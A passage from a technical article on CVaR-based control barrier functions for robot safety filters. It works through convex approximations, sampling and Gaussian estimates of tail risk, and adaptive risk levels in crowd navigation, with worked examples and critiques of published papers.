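mean of h(next) − k × standard deviation of h(next) ≥ α h(now)

with k = 1.64 at β = 0.05. The standard deviation is convex in u, so the admissible set is convex. CVaR gives the same constraint with k = 2.06, and its advantage in computation disappears. Nemirovski and Shapiro (2006), in *Convex Approximations of Chance Constrained Programs*, caution that a convex set is not enough, since the solver must also be able to calculate the probability. If a linear constraint has random coefficients spread uniformly over a box, for example, its admissible set is convex for β below one half. But calculating the probability precisely becomes intractable as the number of coefficients grows, unless P = NP.

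### In what sense CVaR is the tightest approximation

Researchers often call CVaR the tightest convex approximation of a chance constraint. Nemirovski and Shapiro proved a narrower result, about one family of approximations.

Let Y = α h(now) − h(next) be the amount by which the next score misses the bar. The chance constraint is P[Y > 0] ≤ β. The probability is the average of a penalty that equals 1 when Y is positive and 0 otherwise, and the jump in this penalty makes the problem non-convex. Nemirovski and Shapiro replace it with a convex, nonnegative, nondecreasing function ψ that equals 1 at zero and is greater than 1 for positive arguments. Since ψ is never below the original penalty,

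P[Y > 0] ≤ E[ψ(Y/t)] for every t > 0

The chance constraint holds if the right-hand side is at most β for some t. Multiplying by t gives the condition t E[ψ(Y/t)] ≤ tβ, which is jointly convex in u and t when h(next) is concave in u. The solver can therefore optimize over t and the control together.

A lower ψ gives a tighter bound, so the question is how low ψ can be. A convex function lies on or above its tangent, and at zero the tangent of ψ is 1 + ay for some slope a. (At a corner, a is the slope on the right.) Because ψ is also nonnegative, it is at least max(1 + ay, 0). The slope makes no difference, since t already rescales Y, which leaves

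ψ(y) = max(1 + y, 0)

as the best choice. Substituting it into the condition and writing z = α h(now) + t gives

z − (1/β) E[max(z − h(next), 0)] ≥ α h(now)

This is the CVaR condition, with the same threshold z as in the quadratic program. Choosing ψ(y) = exp(y) instead gives the stricter EVaR condition.

At the wall, with u = 0.14, the best t is 0.66 − 0.5 = 0.16. The small slip leaves the robot 0.16 m above the bar, so its penalty is zero. The skid leaves it 0.64 m short, so its penalty is 1 + 0.64/0.16 = 5. The bound is therefore 0.01 × 5 = 0.05, equal to β, although the actual probability of missing the bar is 0.01. The approximation counts one skid as five failures, so CVaR limits the robot's advance to 0.14 m, while the chance constraint would allow 0.30 m.

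CVaR is the tightest approximation within this family, but other convex sets that satisfy the chance constraint can be larger. In the warehouse, the interval from 1 to 2 is such a set, while the CVaR set at the same β is empty.

Jiang and Xie study ALSO-X, a method that does at least as well as CVaR whenever the constraints and the set of possible decisions are convex.

1. Set a limit r on how far the control may be from u_nom.
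2. Among the controls within that limit, find one with the lowest average shortfall, E[max(Y, 0)]. This is a convex problem.
3. Check whether this control satisfies the chance constraint. If it does, reduce r; otherwise increase it.
4. Repeat until r stops changing noticeably.

At the wall, the control with the lowest average shortfall is u = 0.8 − r, which moves the robot least towards the wall. With r = 1, the robot retreats 0.2 m and passes. With r = 0.5, it advances 0.3 m and passes, but with r = 0.25 it advances 0.55 m and fails. The search settles at r = 0.5, the exact solution of the chance constraint. In earlier tests that Jiang and Xie cite, the method came within 4 per cent of the best possible objective on every problem.

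ALSO-X solves several convex problems per time step instead of one, and its final check does not account for how severe a violation is. It may also fail in the warehouse example, because every control between −1 and 1 has the same average shortfall but only the two endpoints satisfy the chance constraint. It suits a designer who uses CVaR only as a substitute for a probability and has computing time to spare.

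### A sign error and a harder problem

Ahmadi and colleagues did not formulate their filter as a quadratic program. The misprinted formula in their 2020 paper gives the upper-tail average, which is the highest mean over the set of distributions Q and therefore convex in the score. Requiring a convex function to be at least some value generally gives a non-convex set. For example, u² ≥ 1 allows u ≤ −1 and u ≥ 1 but nothing in between.

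Ahmadi and colleagues therefore treat the filter as a difference-of-convex program, in which a constraint may contain one convex function minus another. They solve it with the convex-concave procedure, which replaces the function that makes the problem nonconvex with its tangent at the current guess, solves the resulting convex problem and repeats from the new solution. They acknowledge that this finds only local solutions. With the lower-tail formula, their linear problem would have been convex from the start.

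The printed program has a further flaw, which removes the safety condition altogether. The upper-tail average is a minimum over the threshold z, so every z would have to clear the bar. But the program treats z as a decision variable, and the solver needs only one value that works. The expression it checks is

z + (1/β) E[max(h(next) − z, 0)] ≥ α h(now)

Setting z = α h(now) satisfies this for every control, because the second term is never negative. The program as printed would therefore return any nominal command within the control limits, however dangerous.

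The code for the same paper's simulations most likely used the lower tail, not the upper. The walking robot stopped short of an obstacle at β = 0.1 but went past it at β = 0.999, whereas an upper-tail average would make the filter more permissive at the smaller β. The convex-concave procedure was also unnecessary for a single wall, because the noise in the robot's model only adds to the next state. One linear constraint with a precomputed CVaR would have been enough.

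The first preprint, *Risk-Sensitive Path Planning via CVaR Barrier Functions* (Ahmadi, Xiong and Ames, November 2020), contained both the upper-tail formula and the difference-of-convex program. The abstract of the journal version, *Risk-Averse Control via CVaR Barrier Functions* (June 2021), still proposes difference-of-convex programs. The unnecessary method therefore reached the journal, but this does not prove that the wrong formula did, because a paper can print the correct formula and still call CVaR convex, as Singletary and colleagues did in 2022. Wang and colleagues also printed the lower-tail formula in 2025, although they took their definition of a CVaR barrier function from the journal version.

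### Where convexity fails

Circular obstacles are the most common difficulty. Suppose a robot on a dry floor is two metres from the centre of a pillar with a radius of one metre, and u is its displacement in the plane. The score is the squared distance to the centre minus one, so it starts at 3. With α = 0.5, the next squared distance must be at least 2.5, so the robot must end its step at least 1.58 m from the centre. The admissible controls are therefore those outside a disc. This set is not convex, because the robot may end its step to the left or right of the pillar but not halfway between.

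This problem arises even without noise, and it remains when CVaR is used. Wang and colleagues use slack variables to write their crowd-navigation constraints as inequalities that are linear in the scores, but the scores are not linear in the control. Their basic squared-distance score is nearly linear. The control is an acceleration of at most 3 m/s² along each axis, which contributes at most 0.015 m to the robot's movement along that axis in a 0.1-second step, so the quadratic term adds less than 0.0005 m² to the score. The score in their full method enlarges the safety distance when a robot and a pedestrian approach each other. It depends on the direction of their relative velocity, so its dependence on the control is more complicated.

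Nonlinear dynamics cause the same difficulty even with an affine score. Singletary and colleagues study a cart-pole, a cart with a pole hinged to it, using the score −2a·p − v|v|, where p is the cart's position, v its velocity and a a maximum acceleration chosen by the designer. Because −v|v| is concave for positive v but convex for negative v, the convexity argument does not apply. They solve the problem with a general nonlinear solver in about 0.7 milliseconds per step, and attribute the lack of difficulty to the filter's one-step horizon.

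A more specific reason is that the cart has only one control, and pushing harder to the right lowers the next score for every value of the noise. CVaR is monotone, so the CVaR of the score falls too. The admissible forces are therefore all those up to some limit, which is a convex set even though the constraint function is not concave. With two or more controls, a robot usually has no such guarantee of convexity. If a local solver returns a control that satisfies the true condition, that control is safe even if it isn't the closest to u_nom. The greater danger is that the solver fails to find any admissible control.

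### Ways to restore convexity

For the pillar, the designer can replace the disc with a half-space, the region on one side of a straight line. The line touches the pillar at the point nearest the robot, and the robot must stay on its own side. The score is then the distance to the line, which is affine in position. The line is one metre ahead of the robot, so the constraint is the same as for the wall in the earlier examples. On the slippery floor, the forward limit is again 0.14 m, with no limit on sideways movement.

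The filter can draw a new line at each step without losing the guarantee. The distance to the line is never more than the distance to the pillar, and the two are equal at the robot's present position. If the condition holds for the line, it therefore holds for the distance to the pillar as well:

CVaR[distance to pillar(next)] ≥ CVaR[distance to line(next)] ≥ α × distance to pillar(now)

The drawback is that the robot cannot use any of the space beyond the line. A point 1.5 m ahead and 2 m to the side is more than a metre from the pillar, but the half-space excludes it. In a crowd, such lines can leave very little room. Wang and colleagues make this criticism of a method that computes half-spaces from sampled obstacle trajectories and plans for the worst distribution in a set.

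If the designer wants to keep the squared distance, the filter can replace it with its tangent in u. A convex function lies on or above its tangent, so the linearised score never exceeds the true one. For the pillar on a dry floor, the tangent at u = 0 permits a forward step of 0.375 m, compared with 0.42 m under the exact condition. The filter can recover some of the difference by taking a new tangent at the solution and solving again, which is called the convex-concave procedure. Each intermediate solution satisfies the true condition, so the filter can stop whenever time runs out.

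For a general nonlinear system, the linearised score may be above the true one, so the designer has to allow for the error. Suppose a robot moves half a metre per step and controls its heading u relative to a wall beside it. Its distance from the wall changes by −0.5 sin u, which the linear model replaces with −0.5u. For angles up to half a radian, about 29 degrees, the two expressions differ by at most 1.03 cm. Subtracting 1.1 cm from the linearised score therefore gives a safe condition that is affine in u.

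Singletary and colleagues propose including the linearisation error in the random disturbance, but leave this for future work. Ahmadi and colleagues had already done something similar for their walking robot, using a linear model of its steps and treating the difference from a detailed simulation as noise. This can be less cautious than a fixed margin because large errors may be rare. However, the error depends on what the robot is doing, and the theory assumes noise that is independent of the state and the control. A designer who relies on the CVaR guarantee would have to check the error distribution separately for different speeds and step lengths.

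Continuous-time conditions avoid the problem in another way. If the rate of change of the state is f(x) + g(x)u, then the rate of change of any smooth score is

dh/dt = ∇h(x)·f(x) + ∇h(x)·g(x)u

where ∇h is the gradient of h. This is affine in u however curved h is, so the noise-free continuous-time filter is a quadratic program even with circular obstacles.

A computer still must apply each command for a finite time. For a robot whose control is its velocity, the continuous-time condition uses the tangent of the score at u = 0. This is safe for the pillar because the score curves upwards. In the corridor, the score curves downwards and its gradient is zero on the centre line, so the tangent doesn't limit sideways movement there. A single command could carry the robot 0.6 m sideways and out of the safe set. The discrete-time corridor condition is already convex, so the designer should keep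 it.

Noise makes the continuous-time limit harder to use with CVaR. Over a short interval Δt, steady motion changes the score in proportion to Δt, but the standard deviation of continuous Gaussian noise grows with √Δt. Suppose the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1 m after one second, and β = 0.05. A robot at the boundary that receives ten commands per second must back away at about 0.65 metres per second to offset the CVaR of the noise. At a hundred commands per second, the required speed is 2.1 metres per second, and it grows without limit as the interval shrinks. A designer can still use the affine approximation for the effect of the control, but must fix the time step and compute the CVaR of the noise over that step.

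## Computing the tail from samples, formulas or moments

The slippery-floor example listed every possible slip and its probability, so computing its CVaR took one line of arithmetic. For a real robot, an engineer usually has only recorded disturbances, a fitted distribution, or a mean and a covariance. These give different CVaRs for the same floor, and some of the resulting errors let the robot get too close to the wall.

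### Samples

Averaging the lowest βn of n recorded or simulated scores gives an estimate of CVaR. The sample-based quadratic program does this implicitly. With β = 0.01 and 100 draws, βn is 1, so the estimate is just the lowest score. On the slippery floor, 37 per cent of samples of this size contain no skid (0.99¹⁰⁰ = 0.37). In those samples, the estimate for w is almost always −0.2 m, although the true CVaR at this level is −1 m.

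Small samples also err on the dangerous side on average. Rockafellar and Uryasev's formula takes a maximum over the threshold z, and the best threshold for a particular sample gives a value at least as high on that sample as the true threshold does. For 100 draws at β = 0.01, the average estimate is −0.71 m. More draws help, but long runs need a very small β. A 99 per cent guarantee over 100 steps uses β = 0.0001, which requires a million draws to put about 100 in the tail.

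Simulations can also cut off the tail of the noise. In their 2025 crowd-navigation tests, Wang and colleagues assume Gaussian position noise but sample it only within three standard deviations on each axis. This causes a small error at β = 0.01, the smallest fixed level they test, where the CVaR of a Gaussian variable changes from 2.67 to 2.53 standard deviations below the mean. At β = 0.0001, the true CVaR is 3.96 standard deviations below the mean, but an estimate from the truncated samples cannot go beyond three.

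The cut-off does more harm when the noise has rare, large outcomes. On the slippery floor, w has a standard deviation of 0.108 m, so a skid lies nine standard deviations below the mean, and a cut-off at three removes every skid. The CVaR at β = 0.05 then rises from −0.36 to −0.20, and the filter lets the robot advance 0.30 m instead of 0.14 m.

### How large the sampling error can be

Pariente and Indelman (2025), in *Bounding Conditional Value-at-Risk via Auxiliary Distributions with Bounded Discrepancies*, restate a bound that Brown proved in 2007. For a score with a continuous distribution on an interval of length R, it says that with probability at least 1 − δ

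true CVaR ≥ sample CVaR − R √(5 ln(3/δ) / (βn))

Suppose slips vary continuously between 0 and 1 m, with β = 0.01 and δ = 0.05. With 100 draws the allowance is 4.5 m, which is useless because no slip is longer than 1 m. With 10,000 draws it is 0.45 m, and reducing it to 0.1 m takes about 205,000 draws.

A later bound by Thomas and Learned-Miller also covers discrete outcomes. It starts from the fact that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the true probability of a score below any threshold exceeds the share of draws below it by at most

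ε = √(ln(1/δ) / (2n))

The safe response is to assume that the sample has missed a fraction ε of outcomes, all of them as bad as possible. Pariente and Indelman write the result in a form that is easy to read:

true CVaR at β ≥ (1 − ε/β) × (sample CVaR at β − ε) + (ε/β) × (worst possible score)

With 10,000 draws from the slippery floor and δ = 0.05, ε is 0.012. If the draws contain each slip in its true proportion, the bound at β = 0.05 is −0.56 m, while the true CVaR is −0.36 m. A robot that relied on the bound would have to retreat 6 cm. The sample estimate of CVaR is much more accurate, with a standard error of about 1.6 cm. The bound is much lower because it has to hold for every distribution on the same range, including those with disasters too rare to appear in the data.

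If ε is at least β, the bound is the worst possible score, regardless of the data. Avoiding this takes about 600 draws at β = 0.05 and 15,000 at β = 0.01. Pariente and Indelman describe Thomas and Learned-Miller's newer bounds as tighter than Brown's, but this is not always true in the direction that matters for safety. With 10,000 draws at β = 0.01, Thomas and Learned-Miller's bound is still the worst possible score, while Brown's subtracts 45 per cent of the range.

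Both bounds need a worst possible score. Thomas and Learned-Miller originally claimed that theirs did not, and Thomas corrected this in *Concentration Inequalities for Conditional Value at Risk Errata* (2020). Gaussian noise has no worst value, so neither bound applies to it. *Concentration bounds for empirical conditional value-at-risk* (2018) derives error bounds for unbounded variables, but has to assume thin tails.

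A filter raises two further difficulties. First, it chooses the control after seeing the draws, so it may pick one that looks safe only because the sample missed its bad outcomes. If the noise is added to the score, one bound on the CVaR of the noise covers every control. Otherwise the designer needs a bound that holds for all controls at once, or fresh draws to check the chosen one. Second, each sample has a chance δ of being misleading. A data set collected before the run carries this risk once, but a filter that draws a new sample at each step takes it each time.

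Pariente and Indelman's inequality also applies to simulators. In this case, ε is the largest amount, across all thresholds, by which the real probability of scoring below a threshold exceeds the simulated probability. If ε could be as large as five percentage points, the only guarantee for the worst 5 per cent of outcomes is the worst possible score, even with unlimited simulated data.

### The Gaussian formula

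If the next score is Gaussian with mean μ and standard deviation σ, no sampling is necessary. Write the score as μ + σZ, where Z is a standard normal variable, and let q = Φ⁻¹(β) be the β-quantile of Z. The CVaR of Z is its average below q:

(1/β) ∫ z φ(z) dz, taken from −∞ to q

The derivative of φ(z) is −z φ(z), so the integral equals −φ(q). This gives

CVaR = μ − σ φ(Φ⁻¹(β)) / β

At β = 0.05, q is −1.645 and φ(q) is 0.103, so the CVaR is μ − 2.06σ. A Gaussian variable falls below that level 2 per cent of the time. A CVaR filter at 5 per cent therefore permits the same controls as a chance constraint at 2 per cent, and every other β has a matching probability. In a Gaussian distribution, σ determines both how often bad outcomes occur and how bad they are, so CVaR adds no separate information about severity.

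*Response-Aware Risk-Constrained Control Barrier Function With Application to Vehicles* (2026) uses this formula in a filter for vehicles and proves that, for β below one half, the formula's coefficient is larger than that of a chance constraint at the same β. A designer could also get the same extra caution from a chance constraint by lowering the permitted probability. The paper reports no safety violations on roads with patchy or low grip. In its tests, keeping one more variance term in σ hardly improved safety, but made the filter more cautious and the vehicle worse at following its path.

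The formula requires the score to be Gaussian, which is not guaranteed even when the noise is Gaussian. One example is the corridor score 0.25 − y², where the next position y is centred on the middle line with a standard deviation of 0.2 m. The score has a mean of 0.21 and a standard deviation of 0.057, so the formula gives a CVaR of 0.093 at β = 0.05. The true value is 0.027, because squaring y makes the score's lower tail longer than a Gaussian's. If the condition requires a CVaR of at least 0.05, a filter using the formula accepts a control that it should reject.

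### Gaussian mixtures

A pedestrian may walk straight on or swerve to either side, and a single Gaussian describes this badly. Wang and colleagues' 2026 system, which trains the filter together with a reinforcement-learning policy, uses a Gaussian mixture with a forward mode of weight 0.6 and two sideways modes of weight 0.2 each. Let H be the rate of change of h plus a positive multiple of h, so that the continuous-time barrier condition is H ≥ 0. Within mode m, H is Gaussian with mean μₘ and standard deviation σₘ.

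The CVaR of the whole mixture has no such simple formula, since one must first search numerically for its VaR. Wang and colleagues avoid the search by imposing the Gaussian condition on each mode separately:

μₘ − σₘ φ(Φ⁻¹(βₘ)) / βₘ ≥ 0 for every mode m

The mean is affine in the control and the standard deviation does not depend on it, so each mode adds one linear constraint. With three modes and the three nearest pedestrians, the quadratic program has nine such constraints.

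This does limit the probability of a violation. Each mode violates H ≥ 0 with probability at most βₘ, so the mixture violates it with probability at most the weighted sum of the βₘ. Wang and colleagues require that sum to equal β, and their guarantee for a whole run uses only this probability.

They also call the mode-by-mode condition a "sufficient surrogate" for the CVaR constraint on the mixture, which is wrong. For example, two modes with equal weight could have means of 1.755 and 17.55 and standard deviations of 1 and 10, respectively. At β = 0.1 the Gaussian coefficient is 1.755, so each mode has a CVaR of zero and satisfies the condition. But the CVaR of the mixture is about −0.62.

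The calculation also shows why. The mixture's VaR is the level q at which

½ Φ(q − 1.755) + ½ Φ((q − 17.55)/10) = 0.1

which is q = 0.734. Below it lie 15.4 per cent of the narrow mode and 4.6 per cent of the wide one. The narrow mode's part has an average of 0.21 and makes up 77 per cent of the tail. The wide mode's part has an average of −3.39 and makes up the other 23 per cent:

0.77 × 0.21 + 0.23 × (−3.39) ≈ −0.62

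Each separate condition covers the worst 10 per cent of one mode. The mixture's tail extends further into the wide mode, where the outcomes are much worse. The probability of a violation is still 4 per cent, well within the 10 per cent limit.

A designer who needs the CVaR of the mixture can put the mixture into Rockafellar and Uryasev's formula:

z − (1/β) Σ wₘ E[max(z − Hₘ, 0)] ≥ 0

Here wₘ is the weight of mode m, and each expectation equals (z − μₘ) Φ(d) + σₘ φ(d), with d = (z − μₘ)/σₘ. The constraint is jointly convex in the control and z, so the filter can optimize over both at once. But the constraint is no longer linear, so the filter is not a quadratic program.

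In their implementation, Wang and colleagues give every mode of a pedestrian the same level, βₘ = β. The weights then drop out of the constraints, so a swerve with weight 0.2 restricts the robot as much as one with weight 0.0001. This protects against wrong weights, which are hard to estimate for rare behaviour, but it can be very cautious. If we treat the three outcomes on the slippery floor as three extremely narrow modes, the robot has to satisfy the constraint in the skid mode too, and the filter becomes the worst-case filter. The mode-by-mode condition can therefore be stricter or looser than CVaR.

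If the modes have different levels, the guarantee again depends on having the right weights. Wang and colleagues take their weights directly from the simulator. With β = 0.1, the designer could assign 0.05 to the forward mode and 0.175 to each sideways mode, since 0.6 × 0.05 + 0.4 × 0.175 = 0.1. The forward margin would rise from 1.75 to 2.06 standard deviations and the sideways margins would fall to 1.47. This may be worthwhile, because the sideways modes have twice the standard deviation.

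### Only a mean and a covariance

Sometimes an engineer trusts the mean and covariance of the noise but not the shape of its distribution. In *A Risk-Aware Control*, Masako Kishida requires the CVaR condition to hold for every distribution with the given mean and covariance. For a linear score, the lowest CVaR among them is

μ − σ √((1 − β)/β)

At β = 0.05 this is μ − 4.36σ, more than twice the Gaussian margin.

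The result follows from a bound that Scarf published in 1958, which *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2024) proves. For a score with mean zero and standard deviation σ, the largest possible average shortfall below z is ½(√(z² + σ²) + z). Putting this into Rockafellar and Uryasev's formula leaves

max over z of { z − (1/(2β)) (√(z² + σ²) + z) }

Setting the derivative to zero gives z/√(z² + σ²) = 2β − 1, and substituting this z back gives −σ√((1 − β)/β). The distribution that attains this value has two outcomes. At β = 0.05, the score is 4.36σ below the mean with probability 0.05 and 0.23σ above it otherwise.

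In that distribution the worst 5 per cent of outcomes are all equally bad, so their average equals the VaR. The worst-case VaR therefore has the same coefficient, which *Theory and Applications of Robust Optimization* (2010) derives from a Chebyshev bound. Kishida's condition always implies the worst-case chance constraint, that h(next) ≥ α h(now) with probability at least 1 − β under every allowed distribution. The two are equivalent if h(next) is convex or quadratic in the noise, which covers safe sets that are half-spaces or ellipsoids. In those cases, constraining the worst-case CVaR permits the same controls as limiting only the probability of violation at the same level β.

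The following table gives the number of standard deviations that each condition subtracts from the mean.

| β | Gaussian chance constraint | Gaussian CVaR | Mean and covariance only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.52 | 1.16 | 1.53 |
| 0.10 | 1.28 | 1.75 | 3.00 |
| 0.05 | 1.64 | 2.06 | 4.36 |
| 0.01 | 2.33 | 2.67 | 9.95 |
| 0.0001 | 3.72 | 3.96 | 100 |

The margins in the last column make long runs difficult. At β = 0.0001, noise with a standard deviation of 10 cm needs a margin of ten metres. If the noise is Gaussian, even the margin at β = 0.05 is so large that the score fails to meet the threshold only about once in 150,000 steps.

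The worst-case formula protects only against distributions with the mean and covariance it is given, so these must also be right. Suppose 100 draws from the slippery floor contain five small slips and no skid. Their mean is −0.01 m and their standard deviation is 0.044 m, so the formula gives −0.20 m. With the true moments, it gives −0.49 m. *Theory and Applications of Robust Optimization* describes an extension in which the moments are known only to lie within a set, and other methods build the set of distributions from data.

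How easily a filter can use worst-case CVaR depends on the safe set. For a half-space, Kishida's condition is exactly one linear constraint, with a margin the designer can compute in advance. A polytope (a region with flat faces) needs one such constraint per face. Each face has its own risk level, so the probability of staying inside the whole polytope can be lower than the probability for any single face. In both cases the filter is a quadratic program.

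An ellipsoid is harder because its score is quadratic in the state, so the control multiplies the noise. For a given control, a semidefinite program (a convex problem over matrices) can compute the worst-case CVaR. To find a control, Kishida separates the product of control and noise from the rest of the loss, bounds it one component at a time, and adds the two risks. Worst-case CVaR is subadditive, so this sum is at least the risk of the whole loss, but using it can rule out acceptable controls. The equivalence with a chance constraint holds only for the original condition, not for this stricter replacement.

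Kishida tested all three shapes on a simulated inverted pendulum, with β = 0.3 and Gaussian noise, and the plotted trajectories stayed inside the safe sets. For the half-space, the margin is 1.53σ, so under Gaussian noise the barrier condition fails in at most about 6 per cent of steps, far below the permitted 30 per cent. The simulations therefore show that the filter works under mild noise, but don't test it on the distributions it was designed for.

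### When the robot must estimate its own state

A Kalman filter tracks a linear system from noisy measurements and produces an estimated state and the covariance of its error, which are exactly the inputs that worst-case CVaR needs. Kishida (2024), in *Risk-Aware Control of Discrete-Time Stochastic Systems*, combines the two. Since the present score is now uncertain as well, the condition applies to both scores together:

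worst-case CVaR[h(next) − α h(now)] ≥ 0

Evaluating the difference avoids counting the same error twice. Suppose the position estimate of the robot at the wall has a standard deviation of 0.1 m and α = 0.5. If the robot is 10 cm closer to the wall than estimated, the next score is 10 cm lower, but the bar is also 5 cm lower, so only half of the error remains. The combined standard deviation of the remaining error and the slip is √(0.05² + 0.108²) = 0.119 m. At β = 0.05 the robot must retreat 4 cm, whereas with perfect sensing it could advance 1 cm.

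The condition needs a companion, because h(next) ≥ α h(now) does not help if the present score may be negative. Kishida requires a suitable control only when the worst-case CVaR of the present score, ρ[h(now)], is at least zero. Superadditivity then gives

ρ[h(next)] ≥ ρ[h(next) − α h(now)] + α ρ[h(now)] ≥ 0

so the predicted next score is also acceptable.

For a half-space, the condition is again one exact linear constraint, and for an ellipsoid, Kishida derives a quadratic constraint that is sufficient for the condition to hold. In a simulation where a vehicle measured its position but not its velocity, the vehicle spent most of its trajectory in the unsafe region under a controller based on the mean, but stayed out of that region under the CVaR controller.

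The Kalman filter can compute its error covariance even when the noise is not Gaussian, but the covariance is then only an average over all possible measurement records. After an unusual measurement, the real uncertainty may be larger than the computed covariance, and the worst-case condition does not cover that difference.

### The methods on the same floor

The table shows each method applied to the slip w at β = 0.05, with the robot one metre from the wall and its position known exactly.

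| Method | What it needs | CVaR used for w | Limit on u | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact calculation | Every outcome and its probability | −0.36 | 0.14 | Rarely available |
| 10,000 draws with an error bound | Data and the worst possible slip | −0.56 | −0.06 | Very cautious at small β |
| Draws cut off at 3σ | Simulated noise | −0.20 | 0.30 | Misses every skid |
| Gaussian formula | Mean and standard deviation | −0.24 | 0.26 | Unsafe if the tail is heavier |
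| Mixture, mode by mode | Mean and spread of each mode | −1.00 | −0.50 | Ignores the weights at equal levels |
| Worst case over distributions | Mean and standard deviation | −0.49 | 0.01 | Margin grows like 1/√β |

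## Setting the risk level when no control satisfies the condition

Lowering β can only lower the CVaR of the next score, so every control admissible at a small β is also admissible at a larger one. A more cautious filter therefore has fewer admissible controls, and at some β it may have none that the motors can deliver.

Suppose the robot on the slippery floor is 0.3 m from the wall and can reverse by at most 0.1 m per step. With α = 0.5, the condition is u ≤ 0.15 + CVaR[w]. At β = 0.05 this requires a retreat of at least 0.21 m, which is more than the robot can manage. At β = 0.10 the CVaR of w rises to −0.20, and any retreat between 0.05 and 0.1 m satisfies the condition. The smallest β that works is 0.08, where the only admissible control is to reverse by the full 0.1 m.

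The safety theorems assume that an admissible control exists at every step. When none exists, they provide no guarantee, but the robot must still act. Such steps are common in a crowd, because several people can approach at once and each adds a constraint.

### The smallest β that works

In their 2025 crowd-navigation study, Wang and colleagues set β at every step to the smallest value, up to a fixed cap, for which some control satisfies the condition. In practice, they test a list of candidate levels in parallel and take the lowest one with a solution.

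The guarantee holds because the admissible sets are nested, so a control that satisfies the condition at the current β also satisfies it at the cap. The earlier induction proof therefore applies with β equal to the cap. It guarantees CVaR safety only at that level, even if β stays near zero for most of the run. With the study's cap of 0.5 and a 13-second run at ten steps per second, the bound (1 − β)ᵀ is 0.5¹³⁰, which guarantees essentially nothing.

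A designer could get a more useful guarantee by limiting the sum of the risk levels β used during a run. Inside the safe set, the chance of leaving at any step is at most the β used at that step. If the levels never add up to more than 0.05, the chance of leaving at some point during the run is therefore at most 5 per cent. However, the filter may reach this limit before the run ends.

At any given state, the adaptive rule finds a control exactly when a filter with β fixed at the cap would find one. But adapting β can make the robot more cautious earlier, so that it reaches fewer states where few or no controls satisfy the condition. Wang and colleagues remark that sometimes no permitted β gives a solution, particularly among moving obstacles.

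The rule also gives the nominal controller little influence over the control when space is tight. At the wall, with a very fine list of levels, the rule would select β = 0.08 and force the full retreat. With a coarse list that jumps from 0.05 to 0.10, it would select 0.10, which leaves the filter a 5 cm range of moves to choose from.

### The dynamic zone

To make the robot react sooner, Wang and colleagues enlarge an obstacle's safety zone when the robot and the obstacle approach each other. Their score is

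h_Z = distance² − R²(1 + Δ)

where R is the ordinary safety distance. Δ is 1 when the two are heading straight at each other, falls with the cosine of the angle as the approach becomes more oblique, and is 0 when they are moving apart. With R = 1 m, a head-on approach extends the zone to 1.41 m. Only the direction of the relative velocity matters, so someone strolling towards the robot enlarges the zone as much as someone running.

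Because the zone contains a buffer, Wang and colleagues argue that the cap on β can rise without weakening the original guarantee. Let h_D be the ordinary score, distance² − R². Then

h_Z(next) = h_D(next) − Δ(next) R²

They treat the last term as a fixed shift and use translation invariance to move it outside the CVaR. They then raise the cap until the looser β uses up the extra margin.

But Δ(next) depends on the obstacle's next position, which is the random quantity in the problem. It also depends on the robot's next velocity, and therefore on a control that the filter has not yet chosen. Suppose R = 1 m and the robot is driving north past a stationary obstacle one metre to its east. At the next step, the obstacle is equally likely to be level with the robot or 0.6 m ahead of it.

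| Obstacle's next position | h_D | Δ | h_Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level with the robot | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.6 m ahead | 0.36 | 0.514 | −0.154 |

At β = 0.5, the CVaR of h_Z is −0.154. At the predicted position, 0.3 m ahead, Δ is 0.287. Adding this value back as a fixed shift gives a CVaR of 0.133 for h_D, but the true value is 0. The error is in the unsafe direction because the obstacle is closest in the outcome where the buffer has vanished.

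The error was probably small in the trials reported below, where the position noise had a standard deviation of 5 cm. For an obstacle a metre away, noise of that size changes Δ by about 0.05 at most. The error also has two easy fixes. The designer can calculate the new cap with the lowest value that Δ(next) can take, or keep the cap at its original level. With the original cap, the proof needs no shift because it applies to h_Z directly, and h_D is never lower than h_Z. Wang and colleagues' 2026 system, in which a trained policy sets both β and the margin, holds the extra margin constant during each step, so the shift is fixed there.

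### How the adaptive rule performs in crowds

Wang and colleagues tested the method in a simulated 12-by-12-metre square. The obstacles avoided one another but ignored the robot, which had a sensing range of five metres. The main comparison used five obstacles in 120 configurations. A run counted as a success only if the robot reached its goal and the filter had a solution at every step.

| Method | Dynamic zone | Success | Collisions | Solution at every step |
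|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive β | Yes | 91.7% | 5.8% | 100% |
| Adaptive β | No | 85.9% | 13.3% | 100% |
| Fixed β = 0.01 | Yes | 68.1% | 0.7% | 68.9% |
| Fixed β = 0.01 | No | 0.8% | 0% | 0.8% |
| Fixed β = 0.99 | Yes | 74.1% | 5.2% | 79.3% |
| Fixed β = 0.99 | No | 57.5% | 10.8% | 68.3% |
| CrowdNav++ | – | 83.3% | 16.7% | – |

The 0.8 per cent success rate for β = 0.01 is one run out of 120. In the other 119 runs, the filter reached a step with no solution, which counts as a failure whatever happens next. The cautious filter had no collisions, so the low rate does not mean that it was dangerous.

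CrowdNav++, a reinforcement-learning policy that predicts where people intend to go, has no such condition to satisfy, and it also controlled a simpler robot that can move in any direction. It succeeded 100 times and the adaptive filter 110 times, a difference that chance alone would produce about one time in twenty. The difference in collisions, 20 for CrowdNav++ and 7 for the adaptive filter, is more convincing. But the adaptive filter took an average of 13.1 seconds to reach the goal, compared with 8.5 for CrowdNav++.

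The dynamic zone accounts for much of the improvement. At β = 0.01 it raised the share of runs with a solution at every step from 0.8 to 68.9 per cent, even though it enlarges the obstacle and leaves the robot less room. This is probably because the robot turned away earlier and so met fewer situations with no solution. With the zone in place, adapting β instead of fixing it at 0.99 removed the steps without a solution but did not reduce collisions.

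Wang and colleagues do not report results for a filter fixed at the cap. Such a filter has a solution in exactly the same states as the adaptive one, so testing it would show how much the adaptation itself contributes. They give 120 configurations for every experiment, but the rates in the ablation, which removes one component at a time (the second, third and fifth rows above), fit 135 runs and not 120. Those rows and the others may therefore not be based on identical runs.

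The adaptive filter had a solution at every step in all seven collisions. Collisions could still occur because a cap of 0.5 permits a lot of risk. Without noise, every β gives the same filter, so adapting β has no effect. In the tests without noise, CrowdNav++ had the highest success rate, and the adaptive method did worse than it did with noise.

The rule has performed less well in harder tests. In 2026, Wang and colleagues tested it on a robot that had to steer like a wheeled vehicle among 20 obstacles that could suddenly veer sideways. Over 500 episodes, the adaptive filter succeeded in 52.0 per cent, a CVaR filter with a fixed level in 54.6 per cent, and an ordinary filter that ignored the noise in 57.0 per cent. These differences are small, but they show no advantage from adapting β by this rule.

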